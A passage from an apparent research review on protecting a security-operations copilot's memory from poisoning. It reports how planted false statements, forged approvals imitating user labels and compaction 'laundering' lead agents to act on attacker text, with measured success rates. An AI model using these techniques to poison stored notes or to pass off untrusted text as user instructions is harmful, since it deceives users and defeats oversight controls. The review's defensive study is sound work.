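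Louck designed the benchmark, wrote the rules that stand in for the competing defences, and built the defence that won. The lineage rule follows MemLineage's approach but does not run its code, and the benchmark assumes that a self-summary cuts the link to the source. That assumption largely decides the outcome for self-summaries, and the benchmark does not show how often an attacker could cut that link in a working system. In the benchmark's favour, the code is public, and Louck gave the lineage rule perfect links to start from.

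Two further tests rely less on scenarios Louck designed. The first reproduced four published memory attacks, which succeeded in 38% of attempts against an undefended agent, 20% against lineage tracking, and none of 1,152 against origin binding. The second used Mem0, a memory product in which a model rewrites content before storing it. Attacks succeeded in half of the undefended episodes and in none of the 96 with origin binding. Origin binding allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. The labels survived the rewriting because the software kept them in a separate record that Mem0 did not change.

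A SOC should worry most about the last column of the table. The perfect score for legitimate actions covers only actions supported by two independent trusted sources. When an untrusted source supplied the detail and nothing corroborated it, origin binding always stopped to ask the user. A copilot might have to do this often.

### MemLineage's own tests

Ouyang and Hou report much better results for MemLineage than its stand-in achieved. Their main test ran three scripted attacks with no live model. Cryptographic signatures on their own stopped one attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Each result comes from a single predetermined run, so the test confirms that the code follows its design but doesn't measure how often MemLineage would stop attacks in real use.

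In a live test, an agent read an outside document, saved a summary and recalled it in a later session. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%.

Louck argues that an attacker can suppress MemLineage's influence estimates until it defaults to "trusted". These results are compatible with that criticism. The scripted test used the simplest version of MemLineage, which gives full weight to every entry that was in the context when the agent wrote a new one, so there was no estimate for an attacker to lower. The criticism applies to the selective version, in which a second model estimates how much each entry influenced the new one.

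Ouyang and Hou themselves show how the selective version can lose a label with no attacker interfering with the estimates. Suppose the second model gives the first rewrite a weight of 0.9 and becomes 30% less confident with each further one:

weight at rewrite k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

The weights after rewrites one to five are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites but disappears at the fifth, and the entry then counts as trusted. A designer who tested only one summary would have thought 0.3 was safe. Five rewrites is plausible in a SOC that condenses case notes into daily, weekly and monthly digests and occasionally merges them.

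The default settings failed in two other ways. In one, the agent saved a note without recording what it had read. In the other, trusted entries in the same context took most of the weight away from the attacker's text. Stricter settings stopped all three failures. The most drastic setting refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded source, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, a direct reminder from the user.

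Fine-grained tracking did help when the agent had to act. In 13 scripted cases, the agent had to do something legitimate, such as pay a bill, with both trusted and untrusted text in its context. A rule that distrusted the whole context refused all 13 actions. A rule that checked each detail separately blocked the attacker's values every time and still completed nine of the actions, sometimes by substituting a value from the trusted bill. A sensible design could therefore use coarse labels for notes but check each detail of an action. This would help a SOC more with actions such as isolating a named machine than with closing alerts.

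### What happens when a conversation is compacted

An agent can lose track of where its information came from even if it has no long-term memory. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many agents have a model summarise it, then discard the original and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and a copilot on a long investigation would need it regularly.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising prompts and conversation formats of nine coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into one block of plain text, with a written label before each message showing who spoke. The other four keep the speaker in a separate field. In each test, the agent had read a file or page containing a false approval made to look like a message from the user. Dabirsiaghi counted how often the summary recorded this approval as the user's own standing instruction,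 in 15 runs per agent across three models.

| How the agent records who spoke | Agents | Laundered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As labels within the text | pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands, Cline | 87–100% |
| In a separate field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

The split is unusually clean, which suggests that the difference comes from the software rather than the models. In a related test on pi alone, models from three companies laundered the planted text at nearly the same rate (67% to 69%). The same text mostly failed without the imitated label.

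Agents with a separate field often kept the planted text in their summaries but attributed it to the document it came from. Summaries can therefore keep the origin without dropping the content, which is encouraging for a store meant to use notes as well as contain them.

Once the origin is lost, further summarising does not restore it. Dabirsiaghi compacted conversations five times in a row. With pi, the laundered share was 67% in every round, and no summary recorded the true source. Safeguards therefore need to apply at the first compaction, because the software discards the evidence immediately afterwards.

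Text attributed to the wrong source in a summary can also keep an agent from acting. When a summary contained a false statement that the user had put a directory off limits, agents planned around the directory 92% of the time, compared with 98% for a genuine instruction and 6% with no instruction. Similarly, a copilot might never examine a server if its summary contains a false statement that an analyst has ruled the server out. An action gate would not catch this, because the copilot would not have attempted any action.

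In live sessions with pi, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. In many of the other sessions, it had inspected the planted material before compaction, and its doubts remained in the summary. Written warnings can therefore help, though they gave no protection in Xu and colleagues' tests. They are too unreliable to be the boundary between tiers.

Better prompting was a weak fix here too. A rule from Gemini CLI that warns the summariser about planted instructions stopped about 13% of laundering with a Claude model and 25% with a GPT model. A check in ordinary code caught 77% of laundering and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate claims. It compares each claim that the summary attributes to the user with both what the user typed and the untrusted text, and marks the claim as unattributed if it resembles the untrusted text more. The more direct remedy is to record the speaker in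 a separate field, or to stop outside text from imitating the labels.

### A summary in the user's place

Keeping speakers apart in the summariser's input does not determine where the summary goes afterwards. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a message from the user. Codex laundered nothing in Dabirsiaghi's tests, but a control that treats user messages as trusted would still treat its summaries the same way.

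Progent, one such control, allows only the actions justified by the user's request. Fei and colleagues had it set new permissions for each request. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, and a notice planted by the attacker gave a different account as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

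The summarising models often flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted facts, and Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well any model could do. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a record when a legitimate source wrote it, and p_A the chance when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two situations. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a system that accepts 90% of genuine records must also accept at least 70% of false ones.

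In the backup case, the distance could be close to zero, because a genuine administrator might have typed the same description. No filter, summariser or judge that reads only the text could then accept the true note more often than the false one. The same limit applies to a human who reads only the sentence, like the second reviewer in the earlier example, who would have had to approve the false note if he would have approved the true one. The first reviewer avoided this limit by checking the administrator's list.

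In the proposed fix, the agent gets the summary, while the permission system gets the user's original messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the software added on arrival. The permission system checks that the messages are complete and in order, and permits nothing if the check fails. Without that check, an attacker could remove a message that cancels an earlier permission, and the permission would still apply. The equivalent in a knowledge store would be an approval that still applies after it has been withdrawn.

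With the fix in place, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. The guarantee covers only details that the user supplied. If the user leaves a detail to a document, the limit on text-only systems applies again, and the software has to authenticate the document's source. In the backup case, nobody had told the copilot about the nightly transfer, so the analyst's messages would not have helped. The organisation would have needed an authenticated copy of the administrator's list.

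### Which labels to keep outside the text

Given these results, the model should write only the text field of the eight-field record described earlier. Ordinary software has to set the author, origin, source evidence, scope, status, reviewer and expiry date, and carry them through every merge and summary. The record also needs links to the entries it was derived from and an exact identifier for whatever an approval covers, such as one server or one job. The text can repeat any of this for readers, as long as no control relies on the repeated copy.

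Missing labels and false labels cause different problems. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20% of the source labels, no attack succeeded, because their software treats an unknown source as untrusted, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Marking 10% of risky actions as harmless let 11.2% through. A store can therefore keep blocking attacks when some labels are missing, though this creates extra work, but it cannot detect a convincing forgery.

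A compromised trusted channel produces forgeries of this kind. Louck tested it with three models by letting the attacker control some of the sources that vouch for an action:

| Sources the attacker controls | Independent sources required | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two, run separately | Two | 67% |
| Two, sharing an upstream provider, counted as two | Two | 67% |
| Two, sharing an upstream provider, counted as one | Two | 0% |
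| Two, run separately | Three | 0% |

The ordinary tiered store relies on a single source for many facts, so it is more exposed than any row of this table. If the attacker in the backup case could edit the administrator's list, they could add the nightly transfer to it. The careful reviewer would open the log, find the job on the list and probably approve the note, and every label on the promoted entry would be accurate. Requiring a matching record in the company's change-approval system would help only if the attacker could not edit that system too. If one administrator account opens both systems, they count as a single source.

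## Experiments on ranking and labelling at retrieval

Even an accurate origin label has no effect until the software uses it. Excluding a low-trust note from the search results amounts to quarantine. The gentler options described earlier are meant to keep the note useful. A ranking penalty or a cap depends on a well-chosen number, and a printed label depends on how the model responds to a warning. Researchers measured the effects of both in 2026, though mostly on question answering and general assistant tasks.

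### False statements in a memory benchmark

In *Utility Under Attack*, dated August 2026, Karunanidhi measured how much of a memory's usefulness survives poisoning. The experiment tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, on LongMemEval, in which an agent answers questions about a chat history of roughly 50 sessions. Aegis stores each exchange as a separate entry and returns 15 entries per question. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, must answer from those entries alone or say that it cannot.

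For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi had another model invent a wrong answer and write three short exchanges that asserted it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the stored text. The attacker knew the questions in advance and reused their wording, but did not refine the text against the search.

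Aegis screens entries before it stores them. With an optional language-model check switched on, the screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It refused none of the 360 false statements, which contained no instructions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved entries | Questions with a planted entry on top |
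| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no ranking penalty | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, penalty at the shipped weight | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, penalty at a raised weight | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

A 20% share of 15 entries is three, so without a penalty all three planted entries reached the model for every question. The penalty that Aegis shipped with removed none of them.

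### Working out the margin

Aegis ranks each memory m for a query q by a weighted sum:

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + w_e · e(m) + w_d · d(m) + w_p · p(m)

Here sim is the similarity to the query and τ is a trust value set by the channel the memory came through. The last three terms cover how useful the memory has proved, its age and other details of its origin. The trust value is 0 for untrusted channels, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones (including the user's own conversation) and higher for privileged and system content.

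Suppose an untrusted entry and an internal entry differ only in similarity and trust. The internal one ranks higher as long as

sim(untrusted) − sim(internal) < w_t × 0.7 / w_s

The shipped weights are 0.15 for w_t and 0.60 for w_s, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted statements scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence because they repeated the question's wording, so they still ranked above it. With w_t raised to 0.35 and w_s lowered to 0.45, the margin is 0.544 and the genuine evidence ranks first.

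In the earlier illustration, the backup note had a similarity of 0.90 and the administrator's list 0.70. If the list counts as internal, the smaller margin at the shipped weights is too narrow to offset this gap of 0.20, so the note still ranks first.

Karunanidhi admits choosing the shipped weight by intuition, although the calculation takes only three lines. Designers of other systems can do the same calculation, because Aegis is not the only system that uses the additive form. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranks documents by ατ + (1 − α)s, where τ is trust and s is similarity. Its margin is therefore the difference in trust multiplied by α/(1 − α).

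### When the true evidence has the low-trust label

Raising the weight seemed to repair part of the damage. But in that test, only planted entries were labelled untrusted, so the label marked every falsehood. Karunanidhi built two more corpora to remove this advantage.

| Corpus | Entries labelled untrusted | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy at the raised weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
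| Main | The planted statements | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| M | The planted statements and many harmless, irrelevant exchanges | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| N | The exchanges containing the true answers, with nothing planted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The penalty worked in Corpus M even though about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. Part of the gain was incidental, because the penalty also removed irrelevant text that might have confused the model. Karunanidhi treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

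On Corpus N, the search returned relevant evidence for 99% of the questions without the penalty and for none with it. Correct answers fell from 103 to 5. The model rarely invented an answer; in 96% of its responses, it said that it could not tell. In a SOC, that kind of failure would send an alert to an analyst, which is safer than closing it on false information but saves no work.

Karunanidhi calls Corpus N a constructed worst case and estimates that losses would be proportional to the share of evidence labelled untrusted, so a system with 10% of its evidence labelled this way would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. For agent-written notes, though, the worst case may be normal, because every note starts at the lowest level of trust under Hu and colleagues' rule. If a fact about the network exists only in a note, a strong ranking penalty could make it unreachable, even if the store's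 designer had decided against quarantine.

The penalty is also harder on true evidence than on planted text. At the raised weight, planted statements still filled 8.8% of the retrieved entries in the main corpus, while genuine evidence with the same label filled none in Corpus N. The formula suggests a reason. To be retrieved at all, an untrusted entry has to beat the fifteenth-best trusted entry, which may have little to do with the question. Take invented similarities of 0.95 for a planted statement, 0.63 for the true evidence and 0.38 for that fifteenth entry, and ignore the smaller terms:

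- Planted statement, untrusted: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.428
- Fifteenth-best entry, internal: 0.45 × 0.38 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.416
- True evidence, untrusted: 0.45 × 0.63 = 0.284

Retrieval returns the planted statement rather than the true evidence because an attacker can write text to match an expected question, which honest writers usually don't do.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is usable for this kind of score, at least with similarities like these. That goes a little beyond the measurements, which covered only two settings. Weights of 0.25 and 0.50, for instance, would give a margin of 0.35, just above the attacker's 0.32. But a good middle setting seems unlikely, because a large store on a single subject probably contains fifteen trusted entries within 0.35 of most honest evidence, and an attacker who optimised the wording could widen the gap.

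### A cap on untrusted entries

Karunanidhi instead proposes the untested cap described earlier, with some room reserved for untrusted entries. A planted entry could not get past the cap by being more similar to the query, and true evidence could not be excluded entirely just because of its label. Karunanidhi says the cap might only move the failure elsewhere.

The published figures give some idea of how tight a cap would have to be. The attack put three planted entries among the 15 results, so a cap of 20% would have removed none of them. A cap of one entry would have removed two, and the model would still have seen the false answer once, alongside the trusted evidence. But in Corpus N without the penalty, untrusted exchanges from the user's real history filled 51% of the results, or between seven and eight entries, and a cap of one would discard most of those. That might not matter when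 one exchange contains the whole answer, but it would when a question requires adding up facts from several sessions.

A cap can't help the agent choose among its own notes, so the case is harder when the true and false statements are both untrusted. They then compete for the same reserved places and are ranked by similarity, which favours the attacker. Neither of the extra corpora combined planted statements with untrusted true evidence, although this is common in a SOC, where the same logs contain both the attacker's text and the facts about what the attacker did.

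### Labels based on signs of an attack

Excluding labelled entries does much less harm when the label tracks whether an entry is false more closely than it tracks the channel the entry came through. *MutMem* (2026), for example, describes a memory that keeps suspected poison for later investigation but labels it so that searches can leave it out. In a test with 500 planted passages aimed at 100 questions, an ordinary search returned at least one planted passage for 94 questions. When the search used the stored labels, it returned none, and accuracy under attack rose from 40% to 65%, with no measured loss of accuracy on clean questions.

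The labels came from a detector that the developer had tuned on the same planted passages, so the experiment shows how much good labels help but not how to produce them. The detector wrongly labelled only four of 18,808 clean memories. In Corpus N, by contrast, the untrusted label covered all the evidence the agent needed. The two experiments used a similar remedy, and their outcomes differed largely because the label meant different things.

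In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for signs of a coordinated attack in the records attached to entries. When a search returns a batch of memories, their software checks whether the same writers produced them, whether they arrived in a burst, and whether their writing contexts overlap. It flags suspicious batches and passes clean ones without calling a language model, and a model judges the borderline ones.

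This arrangement raised the median share of attacks detected from 30% to 100% across four models, three retrieval methods, four datasets and 12 attacks, with 68% fewer calls to the judging model. The metadata check made most of the detections. A model that judged entries one by one caught 31% of attacks in the tests with Llama-3.1-70B and none in those with the smaller Mistral-7B, while the metadata check caught at least 93% in both.

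Deshmukh and Das also calibrate the judge on N examples to limit false alarms. Their bound on the false-positive rate is

α + 1/(N + 1) ≈ 0.082

where α is the rate the operator chooses. Guarantees of this kind hold on average and require new traffic to resemble the calibration examples. A SOC may violate that condition when it matters most. During a major incident, one copilot might write dozens of notes on the same machines within an hour, which is also how a coordinated attack would look.

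The backup note would probably escape detection, because it is a single note with no others to coordinate with. The log lines behind it share a source, but so do the lines from any genuine nightly job. This kind of guard also depends on accurate metadata. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a similar guard for groups of agents, assumes that nobody has forged the recorded writer, channel or scope, and its tests don't include an attacker who can forge them.

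A defence can also use both a memory's origin and its content. *CAPTURE* (2026), a defence for personal assistants, has to tell planted memories from genuine changes of preference. Among attacks written independently of its training program, 50.4% succeeded when the assistant retrieved the most recent memories, 26.3% under a rule based only on provenance, and 18.3% against *CAPTURE*'s trained model. Provenance accounted for most of the improvement but did not come close to stopping the attacks. An attacker who adapted to the model did better, getting planted text into retrievable memory in 34.4% of attempts.

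### Taking the lower of two trust scores

Karunanidhi's formula adds trust to similarity, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, avoids this by taking a minimum. Singh's memory, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates the probabilities as new statements arrive. Each statement gets a reliability score:

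r = min(provenance trust, content trust)

Provenance trust depends on the channel, and content trust depends on the wording, where phrases such as "I think" lower the score and "confirmed" raises it. A confident tone can never lift a statement above the limit for its channel. This limit matters because wording is easy to fake. Singh's own software gave false statements an average score of 0.96 when they were written in an authoritative style and 0.25 when they were hedged.

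Singh simulated an attacker who tried to overturn a fact that four trusted statements had established. The attacker's false statements came through a channel with a trust value of 0.2. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 400 trials.

| How the memory settles a conflict | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The latest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
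| The majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust depends on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The lower of channel and wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The update rule explains why the number of statements made no difference. With two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2, that factor is 0.25, so every repetition makes the false value less likely. At r = 0.5, the factor is 1 and a statement changes nothing. Singh found that the defence held for channels with trust values up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

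Taken literally, the rule would let an attacker discredit a true fact by repeating it through a distrusted channel. Four trusted statements, each with a reliability of 0.9, put the odds in favour of the fact at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Seven repetitions at 0.2 would divide those odds by 4⁷, or 16,384, leaving the odds against the fact. Singh tested only attackers who repeated falsehoods. Treating any score below 0.5 as 0.5 would prevent the attack, because low-trust statements would then leave the odds unchanged instead of lowering them.

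The minimum also suppresses true corrections. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a trust value of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the tests with the most conflicting statements. The problem resembles the one with Corpus N but is milder, and it has much the same cause. The whole defence also depends on labels that Singh assigned by hand in synthetic tests. When the false statements passed through a trusted tool that hid their origin, attacks succeeded every time. Singh identifies tracking the original source as the remedy but did not build it.

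### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem with informants, and the Admiralty code, a grading system in use among NATO countries, handles it without merging the two judgements. The analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
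| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An unreliable source can deliver a report that others confirm (E1), and a reliable source can pass on an improbable one (A5). Singh's minimum loses this distinction between source and claim. It can give 0.2 both to a confident claim from a weak channel and to a hesitant claim from a strong one, although the source needs checking in the first case and the claim in the second.

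The number in the code also has a better basis than Singh's content score, because it depends mainly on whether other information supports the report, and an attacker has much less control over that than over tone. If Aegis had stored a separate grade of this kind, it could have kept an untrusted entry that independent sources confirmed and penalised one that nobody had checked.

The backup note's description field would probably get F6, since anyone who starts a job can fill it in and nothing else in the log supports or contradicts the claim. Checking the administrator's list would change the 6 to a 4 or 5 but leave the letter the same. A person or an independent record has to supply the number, and the hurried reviewer from the earlier example might have given the note a 2 because nightly backups are common. Two grades would at least show the next analyst that the claim came from a source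 nobody could vouch for, which a single "approved" status does not show.

### Warnings on incoming messages

The remaining option is to keep a note in the search results and tell the model how far to trust it. Xu and colleagues found that naming the source in the text of a laundered memory did not stop attacks. Other experiments tested labels in easier conditions, where the label was usually accurate and appeared directly beside the text.

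*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports the largest benefit. Han sent agents malicious requests as messages from other agents, varied the wording of the "untrusted" warning and whether the message pretended to come from the local user, and measured how often the model did anything other than refuse. When messages were honestly marked, strong warnings lowered that rate by 56 to 61 percentage points, and weak warnings achieved between a quarter and a half of that reduction. Strong warnings helped less when the sender was forged, but they still helped overall.

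Han also varied what the agent remembered. Records of similar tasks that had succeeded made the model more likely to comply, records of failures made it less likely, and both effects were larger than any label's. This is discouraging for a SOC that relies on warnings, because a copilot's notes are largely records of what it did before. A note that an earlier alert of the same kind turned out to be harmless could outweigh the warning printed above it. Han's messages also asked the agent to do something harmful, which gives a model a reason to refuse, whereas the backup note only states a fact.

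### The wording of a label

Effects on factual claims can be just as large, but they depend on the exact word. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a false answer in front of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the word that introduced it. Without the false answer, GPT-5.5 got 85.4% of the questions right. With it, the model gave the false answer at these rates:

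| Word before the false answer | GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
| --- | --- |
| "Instruction" | 95.6% |
| "Reference" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Evidence" | 71.6% |
| "Example" | 11.4% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest labels was 56 to 84 points across four models, and "Example" was always the weakest. The labels describe a text's role rather than how far to trust it, so the experiment doesn't show what "unreviewed" would do, but it does show that a designer can't rely on intuition to predict a label's effect. Hu and colleagues call their lowest level of authority "Evidence", but GPT-5.5 might treat a note with that label much as if it had no label. With Llama-3-8B, the invented label "Zorple" raised acceptance of the false answer from 73% to 88%.

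The task also matters. Acceptance of a misleading solution fell almost to zero on arithmetic problems, where the models had to work through the steps. A model can't work out whether an administrator approved a transfer, so the same drop probably doesn't occur with SOC notes of that kind.

Labels that describe the source have weaker effects. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) used Turkish past-tense endings, which can show whether a speaker presents an event as directly known or as reported. Models filled in the ending for 200 sentences that varied in how trustworthy the source was. Gemma-3-27B chose the direct form 98.5% of the time with high-trust sources and 88.9% with low-trust ones. Another model, Orbita, chose the direct form more often with low-trust sources. Choosing a verb ending is very different from deciding on an alert, but the result suggests that models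 may not all interpret "low trust" in the same way.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of source credibility more directly. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, attributed each table to an invented source, and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. There were 7,440 conflicting pairs, each shown in both orders. Although nobody told them to consider the source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts.

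Repetition reversed this preference: when the same social media account's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, a shift of about 30 points on average. Identical tables from two different accounts had a similar effect (34 points). But when a single table named both accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government source, so repeating the text mattered much more than the number of sources.

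Instructing the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not fully restore their original preferences. Retraining one small model and adding a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect. A simpler approach is for the store's software to merge matching notes into one entry that lists its sources, so that the claim appears only once in the model's input. In the backup case, the search could return one line showing that the same account had supplied the description 35 times. Schuster and colleagues caution that duplicates are harder to find in real collections than in their experiment, because different texts can express the same claim.

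### Asking the model to be sceptical

A designer might instead ask the model to evaluate each source. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, rated the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before answering. This barely changed its score on a test of truthful answers, which rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for an estimate. One source sometimes backed its figure with statistics that were impossible for its sample size. These increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did. Yet when the models reviewed such a claim on its own, they could often identify the flaw, and in one of the three subject areas they nearly always did. When a model questioned the impossible statistics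 while estimating, it usually still endorsed the source.

Pradhan and Goley then tried three warnings. A general instruction to think critically had little effect. More specific warnings reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but also tended to reduce that of valid ones, which they call "blanket skepticism". Their figures are somewhat better than that phrase suggests. On a scale from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the source in question), a detailed checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. But the checklist named the exact flaws in advance, and a SOC could do that only for errors it already knew about.

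A copilot's note that a transfer was approved can look rigorous because it gives the job's start time, the number of bytes transferred and the relevant log lines. These details may all be correct, but they don't show whether anyone approved the transfer. A general warning to distrust agent notes would apply equally to accurate notes. A more useful label would identify the approval as the unsupported part.

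## What is lost when agent-written notes are withheld

A SOC that withholds its copilot's notes loses whatever they would have added to the copilot's work. But agents also write guidance that makes their work worse, and withholding that helps. Researchers have compared agents working without guidance to agents using guidance written by themselves or by a person. Most of these comparisons used software and office tasks, and the results depend heavily on whether the agent wrote its guidance before or after doing the work.

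### Guidance written before the work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task calls for them. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Agents did worse with the skills on a few tasks, including one on the intrusion detector Suricata (down 7.4 points), where the skill steered them towards a method they could not debug.

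With three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. An agent first studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it. In a new session, an agent then attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
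| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An audit of selected attempts found several causes. In 10 of 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code attempt, writing the skill used up the time for the task. Other skills contained errors that the agent accepted in the next session. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres. In both attempts that relied on it, the agent ran the supplied conversion without questioning it and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the marking to accept answers based on millimetres too, so the case is better evidence of uncritical reuse than of a plain mistake.

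The size of the deficit probably depends on the set-up. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, agents with self-written skills scored only 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills.

Instruction files for code repositories have smaller effects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from repositories whose developers had written such a file. Compared with having no file, the success rate was 2% lower on average with model-written files and 2.4% higher with the developers' files. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the gap between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). The model-written files also raised running costs by 23%.

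Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files made no measurable difference in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and ruled out effects larger than 10 to 15 points. The agents failed mostly because they implemented the change badly, which facts about the repository could not fix. SOC work differs because a note recording an administrator's answer could be much more useful than one summarising what the copilot can reread.

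### Guidance written from experience

The self-written skills in *SkillsBench* are a poor stand-in for memory, because the agents wrote them before they had done the work. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, has a similar limitation. Its agents had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the task, and the skills usually did not help. *FinSkillBench* suggests that such skills might be useful if they were kept across many tasks and someone could test and correct them, but it did not try this.

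*Skill∞* (2026) tested repeated automatic optimisation of skills, using GPT-6 Luna on *SkillsBench* tasks. The pass rate was 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with skills the model wrote itself, 56.4% with human-curated skills, and 60.7% with repeatedly optimised skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-created skills did better than no skills but worse than human-written ones.

Weaker models can also benefit from a stronger model's experience. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), software compiled skills from verified records of tasks Claude Opus 5.5 had carried out. On a set of banking tasks, these skills raised the weaker models' pass rates from 13.1–46.4% to 21.6–52.8%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

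Verification is harder in a SOC than in software development. A program can test whether code works, but a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one until somebody discovers the attack. The encouraging results therefore apply least well to notes that justify closing alerts.

These comparisons also leave out the case that matters most to a tiered store, which keeps human-curated knowledge available whatever happens to the notes. The loss from withholding notes is only what they would have added:

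loss = performance with curated knowledge and notes − performance with curated knowledge alone

Li and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues, and *Skill∞* each tested self-written guidance in place of human guidance. A large performance gap between agents with no skills and agents with self-written skills could therefore shrink once the agents also had good runbooks.

### Investigations and detection rules

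*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) comes closer to SOC work. Its agents answer questions about attacks on an Azure cloud environment by querying the logs, and they score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for useful intermediate findings. One set-up added a short human-written strategy of using the alert tables as a guide. Another added three examples from earlier runs. A method called Expel distilled rules from a small set of training runs and retrieved similar examples.

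| Guidance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Human-written strategy | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Three past examples | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Expel | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |

Expel scored highest with all three models, although its lead over the human-written strategy was tiny with o3-mini. That strategy was also much less detailed than a real runbook. With GPT-4o, Expel cost about 60% more per question than no guidance, because its rules and examples lengthened the prompt. Using a better model made a bigger difference than any of the guidance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 with no added guidance, though in a test that allowed more steps.

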